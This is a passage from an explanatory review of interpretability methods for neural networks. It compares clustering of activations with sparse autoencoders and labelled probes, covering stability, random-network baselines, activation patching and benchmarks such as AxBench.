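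Each SAE feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. By this fairly generous standard, only 42% of features were shared in an SAE for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B.

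Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. These features were harder to describe on average, but some had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an analyst who trains a single SAE will probably miss some features that have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of what the model uses.

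Smaller SAEs are much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with just 15 features five times, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three larger sizes:

| Study | Features in the SAE | Matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
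| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models and slightly different matching rules, so only the broad trend is reliable. The SAE with a 54.5% match allowed twice as many features to be active at once as the two smaller SAEs in the same study, and Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features also lowers the overlap.

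Nobody appears to have published the same test for a large set of k-means clusters in a language model. The closest equivalent is Rumbelow's comparison of Exemplar Partitioning across five orderings of the data, in which large regions recurred more reliably than small ones. The Qwen author lists stability across seeds as future work. If clusters behave like SAE features, the 64 large ones may well be stable and the 2,048 small ones much less so. The tree structure makes this more likely, because if a boundary between two of the first 64 clusters moves, the data changes for every split below it.

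*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) ran k-means 100 times to group grammatical phenomena by how much each attention head contributes to them, rather than by activations. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. The paper measured agreement with a reference clustering by purity, which is the share of items that belong to the most common reference cluster within their own cluster. Average purity was 0.77 for the language model RoBERTa and 0.50 for BERT. Random clusters scored about 0.28, so BERT's 0.50 is much less impressive than it sounds.

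Changing the inputs is a separate check. The Qwen centroids came from one random sample of a million activations, and another sample might have given different ones. It would be simple to learn two sets of centroids from different documents, use each set to group the same new text, and count how often both put the same pairs of words together.

A more demanding test is whether the groups recur in a different network. Rumbelow gave 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 harmless ones to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran Exemplar Partitioning on each network. Rumbelow took the prompt behind a Gemma region's exemplar and found the Llama region that contained the same prompt. Rumbelow then took the prompt behind that Llama region's exemplar and found the Gemma region that contained it. If the two networks group prompts alike, this should be the Gemma region where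 the search began.

At the layers that best separated the two kinds of prompt, 37 Gemma regions contained only harmful prompts, and 25 of them passed. When Rumbelow randomly re-paired the prompts between the networks 2,000 times, an average of 2.9 regions passed, and never more than 11 did. This is good evidence that the regions are not a quirk of one network. But both networks received the same text, and similar wording could have produced similar groups in each.

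### An untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used SAEs to compare trained and untrained networks. They took the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of each model in several versions:

- the ordinary trained model
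- the model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every token became fresh random noise each time it occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

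For 100 features from each SAE, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of what activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge which examples in a set had the right tokens marked. Features from the control scored close to chance, but features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained one, especially among the larger models. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

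One possible reason is that random weights preserve much of what is in the input. Suppose an input is a mixture of a few items, x = Dz, where z lists the items' strengths and D their directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the strengths, which an SAE can still find. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that the mixture can survive a more realistic layer, and that random layers may even make it look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

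Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. It uses entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "trainers", as one did in an untrained Pythia, has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if features there respond to topics and meanings, but tended to stay low in the random models. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well find more in trained networks than in random ones, and that average explanation scores are bad at showing the difference.

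Clusters probably have the same weakness. If most occurrences of "org" enter a random network as the same numbers, many of them will come out close together, and k-means will form an "org" cluster even though the network has learned nothing. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with a random network for clusters of a language model's activations, and the Qwen study lists it as a test still to be done. Zhang and colleagues compared trained and untrained game-playing agents, but only on how often the agents moved between clusters. It would take little extra work to calculate the entropy of the words in each Qwen cluster before and after randomising the weights.

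Rumbelow's experiment is a partial substitute. It also covered the versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Before this last stage of training, no layer of Gemma had more than 23% of the harmful prompts in regions containing only harmful prompts, while afterwards the best layer had 99%.

The number of regions also changed, and smaller regions are more likely to be all harmful by chance. But the difference remained when Rumbelow compared layers with similar numbers of regions. The figure was 23% with 49 regions before the last stage of training, and 54% with 57 regions after it. The prompts were the same both times, so training must have caused most of the change. However, the earlier network had already learned much from ordinary text, so the comparison only shows the effect of the last stage.

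### The raw inputs

If clustering the words themselves gives the same groups, an analyst has learned only about the text, not the network. Rumbelow had particular reason to check this because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and might have differed in vocabulary.

The check used TF-IDF, a standard method for turning a text into numbers, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in that text and rare in others. Rumbelow applied it to single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then used k-means to make 161 clusters, the same as the number of regions at Llama's best layer. Only 27% of the harmful prompts landed in wholly harmful clusters, compared with 99% to 100% for the two networks' activations.

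Rumbelow also checked whether chance could explain the wholly harmful regions. A region whose only prompt is harmful counts as wholly harmful, but a region with ten prompts has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wholly harmful if half of all prompts are harmful. In the versions before instruction training, Rumbelow shuffled the "harmful" labels among the prompts and kept the regions the same. The share in wholly harmful regions fell almost to zero.

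So shared vocabulary explains little of the separation. But TF-IDF is a weak baseline because it treats "bomb" and "explosive" as unrelated. Clustering the prompts with a small language model that can match synonyms would be a stronger test, and would show whether these networks add anything beyond grouping by topic.

The obvious baseline for the Qwen clusters is even simpler. It puts every occurrence of "org" in one group, every occurrence of "in" in another, and so on, without using a network. Many of these groups would look as coherent as the clusters in the study. This baseline could not separate "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence, so clusters that make this distinction are more interesting than a cluster for one word. But a program that also uses the neighbouring words might find the same distinction.

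Some tasks allow an exact check of the clusters. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a short online post, groups the nearest activations in a small network trained to add four-digit numbers. It reports that the groups reveal separate steps for choosing digits and handling the carry. The post gives a demonstration but no controls. A program could easily work out the carry for every sum and count how often a group mixes sums that have a carry with sums that don't.

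### Telling real clusters from mixed ones

The Qwen author used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge coherence. The test was as follows:

1. For each cluster, take the 20 activations most similar to the centroid. Save each one as a snippet, with its token marked and up to 25 tokens of text on either side.
2. Pick one cluster at random and use its 20 snippets as the real set.
3. Pick 20 other clusters and take one snippet from each. This is the decoy set.
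4. Shuffle the snippets and ask Gemini which set is the real one. Guessing would be right half the time.

The author ran 500 trials for each of the six levels of the tree, from 64 to 2,048 clusters. Gemini was right about 97% of the time, and nearly as often with 64 clusters as with 2,048. The author ran another 500 trials with features from a 65,536-feature SAE trained on the same layer, and Gemini was right about 79% of the time. With 500 trials, chance should move these figures by only a percentage point or two, so repeating the test would almost certainly produce the gap again.

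This result may not mean that the clusters are more coherent, as the author points out. The test had about 10.32 million candidate activations for the 64 clusters, or about 161,000 each, so the 20 snippets for each cluster were the top 0.01%. For the SAE, there were about 2.55 million candidates for 65,536 features, or about 39 each, so the 20 snippets were about half of those available. They would have included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

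Using more clusters doesn't remove the problem. With 2,048 clusters, each still has about 5,000 candidates, and the top 20 are the best 0.4%. A fairer test would draw 20 snippets at random from each cluster and from all the activations of each feature, or take the same top percentage of both. A random draw would also show whether whole clusters are coherent, because the present result, as with Ghorbani and colleagues' trimmed clusters, covers only the examples closest to the centre.

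The test also can't detect the problem with the bell curve. If k-means cuts the curve into 64 slices, the 20 values nearest one centroid will be almost identical, while values from 20 different slices will be spread out, so a judge who sees the numbers will nearly always choose correctly. The judge would also do well with the groups made by sorting words, since 20 snippets with the same marked word are easy to spot. The 97% shows that examples near the centre of a cluster have something recognisable in common, but it doesn't show whether that similarity comes from the network.

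Harder decoys would improve the test. The author could take all 20 from the neighbouring branch of the tree and ask a judge to sort the mixed snippets back into two groups. The judge might do this well for "objects" and "spaces", but might do little better than guess for the two halves of the verb cluster, which would show that the cluster should not have been split.

### Changing the activation

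Even a coherent cluster may be irrelevant to what the network does next. The Qwen author tested this by activation patching, which means replacing an activation while the network is running. Let m be the mean of all activations, a the activation of the last token in a prompt, and c the direction from the mean to a cluster's centroid. The new activation is

a′ = m + ‖a − m‖ × c / ‖c‖

The point a′ lies in the direction of the centroid c from the mean m, and is as far from m as the original point a. If m is (0, 0), a is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), then a′ is (5, 0).

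In one example, the prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally continued with the name of a Java component. The author replaced the last activation using the centroid of a cluster for "org", a word that begins many similar names in Java code. The model then continued with ".jboss.modules", which fits after "org" but not after "java". In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". With the centroid of a cluster for full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

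The later layers evidently processed each centroid much like a real token of that kind. The judging test could not show this, because it didn't involve the network's own output. But two examples don't establish a success rate, and the author reports no comparison with a random direction of the same length. The examples also don't show that the cluster boundaries matter. In the bell curve, a centroid at 0.80 is an ordinary value, and a network would respond to it normally whether or not there was a group around it.

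Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, ran a much larger test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They began with k-means and refined its clusters into regions, each with a centroid and ten directions in which its activations mostly vary. They then took 250 centroids at random in each setting, which avoids the risk of choosing only good examples, and moved an activation x part of the way towards a centroid μ:

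x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

Setting α to 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and setting it to 1 replaces the activation with the centroid. For each of 15 values of α, the researchers generated eight continuations of the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the region's description and, on the same scale, how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low, so gibberish that matches the description perfectly gets 0.

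The centroids' median score was about double that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, where one of the two layers did less well. The centroids also beat directions fitted to labelled examples in most settings. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than any label-free method, as did a more elaborate method trained on labelled data.

This suggests that centroids can influence what a network writes in many cases, not only in two chosen ones. The comparison with SAEs is less clear because the researchers moved activations towards the centroids but added the SAE directions to the activations. The descriptions also came from different sources, and a poor description lowers the score even if the feature has a strong effect.

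Shafran and colleagues also used a benchmark that checks whether a method can find and change a particular piece of information inside the network. For a fact such as a city's continent, the centroids alone scored 86% in Gemma, the same as the centroids and the directions of variation together. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the directions. The network was using differences between activations in the same region, which a cluster number does not record.

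More coherent clusters can also have less influence on the network's output. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* compared two ways to initialise its codebook: ordinary k-means and a spherical version, which groups activations by angle. Disturbing the concepts reduced a classifier's accuracy more with ordinary k-means in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the spherical version did slightly better when a language model judged the concepts. The differences are small, but an analyst who chooses the clusters that are easiest to read may not get the ones that most affect the output.

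## What each approach finds and what it misses

If clusters only reproduced the categories people already use, it would be simpler to label inputs with those categories directly. Dalvi and colleagues checked how far BERT's clusters match such categories by comparing the 1,000 clusters in its last layer with ten existing sets of linguistic categories.

### How much BERT's clusters overlap with existing categories

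A cluster counted as a match if at least 90% of its words belonged to the same category. The researchers trained BERT-based classifiers to tag the words for four of the category sets (parts of speech, semantic tags, supertags and phrases), and used word lists from WordNet and LIWC for two more.

| Set of categories | What it describes | Clusters that match |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Word classes, such as plural nouns (44 tags) | 297 (30%) |
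| Casing | Use of capital letters | 229 (23%) |
| Semantic tags | Kinds of meaning, such as names of people (73 tags) | 96 (10%) |
| CCG supertags | How a word combines with its neighbours (1,272 tags) | 87 (8.7%) |
| Chunks | The phrase a word belongs to (22 tags) | 63 (6.3%) |
| WordNet | Word meanings | 39 (3.9%) |
| First word | Position at the start of a sentence | 35 (3.5%) |
| Letter sequences | Letters that the words share | 20 (2.0%) |
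| LIWC | Psychological categories | 15 (1.5%) |
| Suffixes | Word endings | 5 (0.5%) |

The 886 matches may cover fewer than 886 clusters, because one cluster can match more than one set. For example, a cluster of German place names can count under both part of speech and casing, since its words are all proper nouns that start with a capital letter. The number of clusters that match nothing is therefore between 114, if no cluster matched more than one set, and 703, if all the matches outside part of speech fell on clusters that already matched a part of speech.

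Some clusters fail to match a human label only because the tags are too detailed. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. One cluster contained singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. It matched neither detailed tag because neither kind of noun made up 90% of the cluster, but it fits the broad class "noun". The match rate therefore depends heavily on the tagset, and a high rate can be uninformative, since a tagset whose only tag was "word" would match every cluster.

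A cluster that matches a human label can also capture a distinction missing from the labels. For example, the 30% that match include separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, which the tagset does not distinguish.

The clusters about meaning are the clearest sign that BERT's clusters go beyond the existing categories. At most 15% of the 1,000 clusters match semantic tags, WordNet or LIWC, but human annotators labelled 68.4% of a sample by meaning, according to a later count by Mousi and colleagues. The annotators were told to consider meaning first, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

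### Groups that nobody had listed

Several of BERT's clusters are more specific than any of the ten sets. One contains references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and others separate land, sea and flying animals. These concepts are familiar, but a researcher listing concepts to test might easily have included only "number" or "animal".

Dalvi and colleagues highlight two clusters that may reflect bias. One groups female family roles ("Moms", "Granny", "Aunt") with domestic jobs ("housekeeper", "Maid", "Nanny"). The researchers conclude that BERT learned from its training text to associate these jobs with women, since the sentences containing the words often don't indicate the person's sex. Their example, a headline that praises welfare staff for "good housekeeping", is weak because "housekeeping" there means careful management and doesn't refer to a person. BERT may simply have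 failed to distinguish it from "housekeeper".

The other cluster groups names by region. It contains "Musa" from a list of footballers who had received bookings, although the list doesn't show where the player comes from. The paper describes the cluster as names from the Arab region, but its label in the dataset is "muslim_name". An auditor who had only the label could wrongly conclude that BERT groups these names by religion.

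Dalvi and colleagues warn that a program that decides on loans should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The cluster shows that BERT's activations contain some of this information, but not that a loan program built on BERT would use it. A careful auditor would also have thought to test for ethnicity without the cluster. The link between family roles and domestic jobs is a better example of what clustering might add, because fewer people would have thought to test for it.

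The members of a cluster can serve as labelled examples of the concept it suggests. Dalvi and colleagues took 2,748 occurrences from the cluster of names, added the same number of other words, and looked for the smallest set of neurons that could tell them apart. They needed 19 neurons, compared with 74 for the broader concept "person", and suggest that clustering can help to find specialised neurons. But the names should be unusually easy to pick out, because a linear classifier assigned their labels using BERT's own activations and kept only its high-confidence predictions. The labels for "person" came from an existing dataset, so the comparison favours the names.

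### Why some models' clusters look more familiar

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu and colleagues applied the same 90% rule and got much higher match rates. In the last layer, 87% of BERT's clusters matched a part of speech, as did 83% of RoBERTa's and 86% of those from the multilingual model XLM-R.

The main reason is almost certainly that Yu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to tag parts of speech. A network trained to output "plural noun" for some words and "adverb" for others would tend to separate them in its last layer. Yu and colleagues also used different text and made 600 clusters instead of 1,000. Fewer clusters should, if anything, make a match harder, because larger clusters are more likely to mix categories.

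The researchers used the high match rate to check their clustering in a case where they knew roughly what it should find. The match rate is good evidence for that purpose, but little evidence of how well existing labels would cover an ordinary language model. Most of the discoveries are also in the unmatched clusters. One of these, for example, mixed adjectives and proper nouns about countries, such as "Swedish" and "Sweden", which a person would connect at once but no single part of speech covers.

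Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews gave a less clear result. In 78% of BERT's clusters and 95% of RoBERTa's, at least 90% of the members came from reviews of one sentiment. The figure was 67% for Llama-2, which the researchers had not fine-tuned. The match with known categories therefore depends on both the model and the fine-tuning. Dalvi and colleagues found that even without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's clusters matched parts of speech more often than BERT's did, while BERT's matched WordNet and LIWC more often.

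### Clusters of explanations and a source tag

The most useful thing to discover about a classifier is often that it gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, looked for such cases by clustering heatmaps instead of activations. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) Their method has three steps:

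1. For every photograph in a category, divide the classifier's score among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares R add up to the score: f(x) = Σ R. The shares form a heatmap. If the score is 3.0 and the pixels in one corner account for 2.4 of it, that corner supplied 80% of the evidence.
2. Group the heatmaps with spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between them. It also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and large gaps in that series suggest that the heatmaps form distinct groups.
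3. Look at the groups and decide whether each one is a sensible way to recognise the category.

The researchers applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text in the lower left corner saying where the picture came from, and the classifier relied heavily on this tag. Cutting it out greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* notes that ordinary testing does not reveal this kind of mistake. This is presumably because the test photographs have the same tags.

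This famous example is weaker evidence for clustering than it may appear. The classifier was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, and a neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead. People had also already noticed the tag by inspecting heatmaps one at a time. Clustering then found it again and showed how it fitted into the classifier's overall behaviour. It produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. The last two are one strategy, which the method probably split because the tag's position varies with the picture's shape.

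Clustering revealed that the neural network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The heatmaps for aeroplanes formed distinct groups, one of which highlighted the edges of the pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the others at the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing that the network used the padding. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably.

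A labelled dataset would probably not have revealed the padding, because annotators outline what is in a photograph and the padding was not part of it. Clustering helped reveal it, but people still had to recognise what the heatmaps had in common and change the padding to confirm that it mattered.

### Detecting a concept that somebody has named

Finding concepts that nobody listed is a different task from detecting one that somebody has already chosen. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests detection. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person", each with 144 training texts and 72 test texts. Half the texts in each set contain the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, that the texts are synthetic. The benchmark's makers therefore did not have to annotate 72,000 existing texts for training,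 but somebody with a new concept and ordinary documents would need to label some.

Rumbelow used the benchmark to compare clusters with other methods on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, at layer 20. The clusters came from Exemplar Partitioning, which groups activations without labels. The detector for a concept worked like this:

1. For every cluster, compare each word in a text with the cluster's mean activation, using cosine similarity. The text's score is the highest similarity of any of its words.
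2. Measure how well each cluster's scores separate the 144 training texts.
3. Keep the best cluster and use it alone on the test texts.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. If three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

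| Method | Use of the 144 labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | To train an intervention on the activations | 0.965 |
| DiffMean and linear probe | To fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, best version | To pick a cluster | 0.937 |
| Word counts | To train a classifier | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.921 |
| SAE feature, selected | To pick a feature | 0.911 |
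| SAE feature, not selected | None | 0.755 |

Each concept has 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of test texts. On average, the best cluster puts about 82 of them in the wrong order, a fitted direction about 70, and ReFT-r1 about 45. So a cluster picked for a concept can detect it almost as well as a direction fitted to that concept, even though the clustering algorithm had no information about any of the 500 concepts.

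However, the clusters save no labels in this test. Picking the best cluster takes the same 144 labeled texts as fitting a direction, and the direction works slightly better. Clusters would have an advantage if 10 or 20 texts were enough to pick one but too few to fit a good direction. The benchmark results don't show whether this is true.

The SAE results show most clearly how much the labels matter. The benchmark's concepts are descriptions of SAE features, so each concept already has a matching feature. That feature scored only 0.755. Using labelled texts to choose the best of about 16,000 features instead raised the score to 0.911. A feature's description is evidently a poor guide to which feature best detects the concept. There is no equivalent test in which someone picks a cluster by its name alone, but a large drop would not be surprising there either.

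The clusters' lead over selected SAE features is also less certain than it looks. The score of 0.937 is the best of ten versions of Exemplar Partitioning, which cover five cluster sizes and two ways of representing each cluster. The five versions that represent a cluster by its mean score 0.918 on average, just above the SAE's 0.911. The five that use a single real activation score 0.864 on average, and only one of them beats the selected SAE features.

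A classifier that only counts words scores 0.931, and asking a language model whether the concept is present scores 0.921 without any labelled texts. Neither method uses the network's activations. Many of the 500 concepts must be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone. A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a method can find texts about a concept, but it is weak evidence that the method has found something the network learned.

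Half of the test texts contain the concept, but a practical detector also has to find concepts that are rare. If the scores for texts with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.937 can catch 86% of the texts with the concept while wrongly flagging 14% of the others. Among 10,000 documents of which 100 contain the concept, it would flag 86 correctly and about 1,390 wrongly, so a person would have to read nearly 1,500 documents to find the 86.

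### One cluster for each activation

Because of hard assignment, "Musa" can be in a cluster of names from one region or in a cluster of footballers, but not in both. Human labels and SAE features don't have this restriction.

Rumbelow illustrates the consequences with a word for a colour, whose activation might depend mostly on the colour, less on whether the sentence is English or French, and least on the word's grammatical role. Large clusters would then group words by colour, with English and French together. Smaller ones would split each colour by language, and still smaller ones would split those groups by grammatical role. With three colours, two languages and four roles, this takes 24 clusters, none of which would represent "French" by itself. A method that adds directions together could represent the same combinations with nine directions.

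A second version of the earlier experiment with prompts such as "40 (blue) red" shows how a concept can be common and still have no cluster of its own. The last colour was always red or blue, and yellow appeared only in brackets, in half of the 200 prompts. With a coarse threshold, Rumbelow got two clusters, one for each final colour. A finer threshold split each of these by whether the colour in brackets was yellow, giving four. Neither threshold produced a single cluster for all the yellow prompts. The finer split shows that the activations contained information about yellow, so it would be wrong to conclude from the two coarse clusters that the network ignores it.

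An activation's distances to the clusters retain some of the lost information. In the version with three final colours, an activation's nearest cluster was always the one for the final colour, and its second nearest was the one for the colour in brackets. An analyst who saves the distances to several clusters can therefore detect both colours. The AxBench detector also uses similarity to a cluster's mean rather than cluster membership, so its good score doesn't show that membership alone is enough.

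To measure how much information is lost when activations are replaced by cluster numbers, Rumbelow trained classifiers to predict properties of texts, such as the topic of a news story or the profession of the person described. One classifier received the average activation of each text, and the others received only the share of the text's words in each cluster. The classifiers given cluster shares reached 82% of the first classifier's accuracy with 203 clusters and 90.5% with 20,295 clusters.

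These percentages make the clusters look better than they are, because even guessing gets some answers right. Accuracy was 95.9% with the full activations and 78.6% with the 203 clusters. If guessing is right half the time, the 203 clusters kept about 62% of the full activations' improvement over guessing, and the 20,295 clusters kept about 80%. Smaller clusters keep more of the improvement, but someone then has to interpret a hundred times as many.

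A single cluster can also miss some of the relevant information when an answer depends on several parts of a text. Yu and colleagues found the cluster most relevant to each of RoBERTa's predictions and subtracted its mean from the activation that the model uses to classify the text. This changed 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of predictions about toxic comments, while subtracting a random vector of the same size changed almost none. But when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, subtracting the cluster's mean changed only 9% of predictions. They suspect that the relevant information was spread over several clusters.

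### Concepts that never get a cluster

K-means can leave a rare concept without its own cluster, because it tends to split large groups and merge small ones into others. Exemplar Partitioning is less likely to miss a rare concept, because any activation far from everything else starts a new cluster. But the concept still has to appear before the algorithm stops reading data, and an analyst who discards small, unstable clusters may discard it too.

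The stated weakness of Exemplar Partitioning is that it can miss weak features, rather than rare ones. A feature that always occurs with stronger ones, as yellow did with the final colour, gets its own clusters only when the clusters are small enough to separate everything stronger first. By then there may be too many clusters to read. Cluster names can also hide a weak feature, because people and language models tend to name a cluster after the most obvious thing its members share. Rumbelow suggests asking what distinguishes neighbouring clusters instead, but has not tested this.

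A concept may also be easier to find in some layers than in others. In BERT, clusters that matched WordNet or LIWC were more common in the lower layers, where Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster for family relations and another for directions in space. Someone who clustered only the last layer might have missed both.

For these reasons, the absence of a cluster is poor evidence that a network does not represent a concept. Labels are a much better way to test this. In the colour experiment, someone who suspected that yellow mattered could label the prompts that contain it and fit a direction, even if yellow did not dominate the activations. If the fit failed on new prompts despite plenty of examples, that would be some evidence that the information was missing, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use.

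With labels, people can only test for a concept they already suspect, such as yellow. A probe for "horse" would have worked well on the horse photographs without revealing the source tag.

### Which method suits which question

Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction for SAEs. They argue that the disappointing results mostly come from tasks in which the researcher specifies the concept in advance, and the encouraging ones from tasks in which the goal is to find the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how well classifiers could detect 113 known properties of texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than ones that used the activations directly. This makes sense because an SAE only approximates the activation and loses some information.

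In one encouraging study of what makes people click on news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method can suggest a familiar idea, such as surprise, without anyone knowing beforehand that it matters. People can then label headlines for surprise and test the connection to clicks without the SAE. A feature can suggest the right hypothesis even if it misses some surprising headlines and is therefore a bad detector.

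The paper is about SAEs, but its argument probably applies to clusters too, because a cluster number also contains less information than the activation. On AxBench, both clusters and SAE features did worse than directions fitted to the concept. The division isn't absolute, since Peng and colleagues mention newer studies in which SAEs did well with known concepts, and the best clusters were only 0.009 behind the fitted directions.

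| Question | Where to start | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts mention a known concept? | Ask a language model, or train a classifier on the words | None, or a set of examples |
| Do the activations contain a known concept? | Fit a direction, and repeat it on an untrained network | Examples with and without the concept |
| What does the network group together that nobody has thought of? | Cluster the activations | None until somebody names the clusters |
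| Which concepts occur together in one input? | Use an SAE, or the distances to several clusters | None until somebody names the features |
| Does the network rely on the concept? | Change it in the input or the activation | Depends on how the concept was found |

Most investigations will need more than one of these approaches. In the earlier pneumonia example, clustering might group together X-rays with the hospital's markings. Fitting a direction to labelled X-rays with and without the markings could then help find others like them. Removing the markings, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags, would test whether the network's answer depends on them. If someone suspects the markings but no such group appears, their effect is still worth testing, because the marked X-rays may be in groups with others that share a stronger feature.
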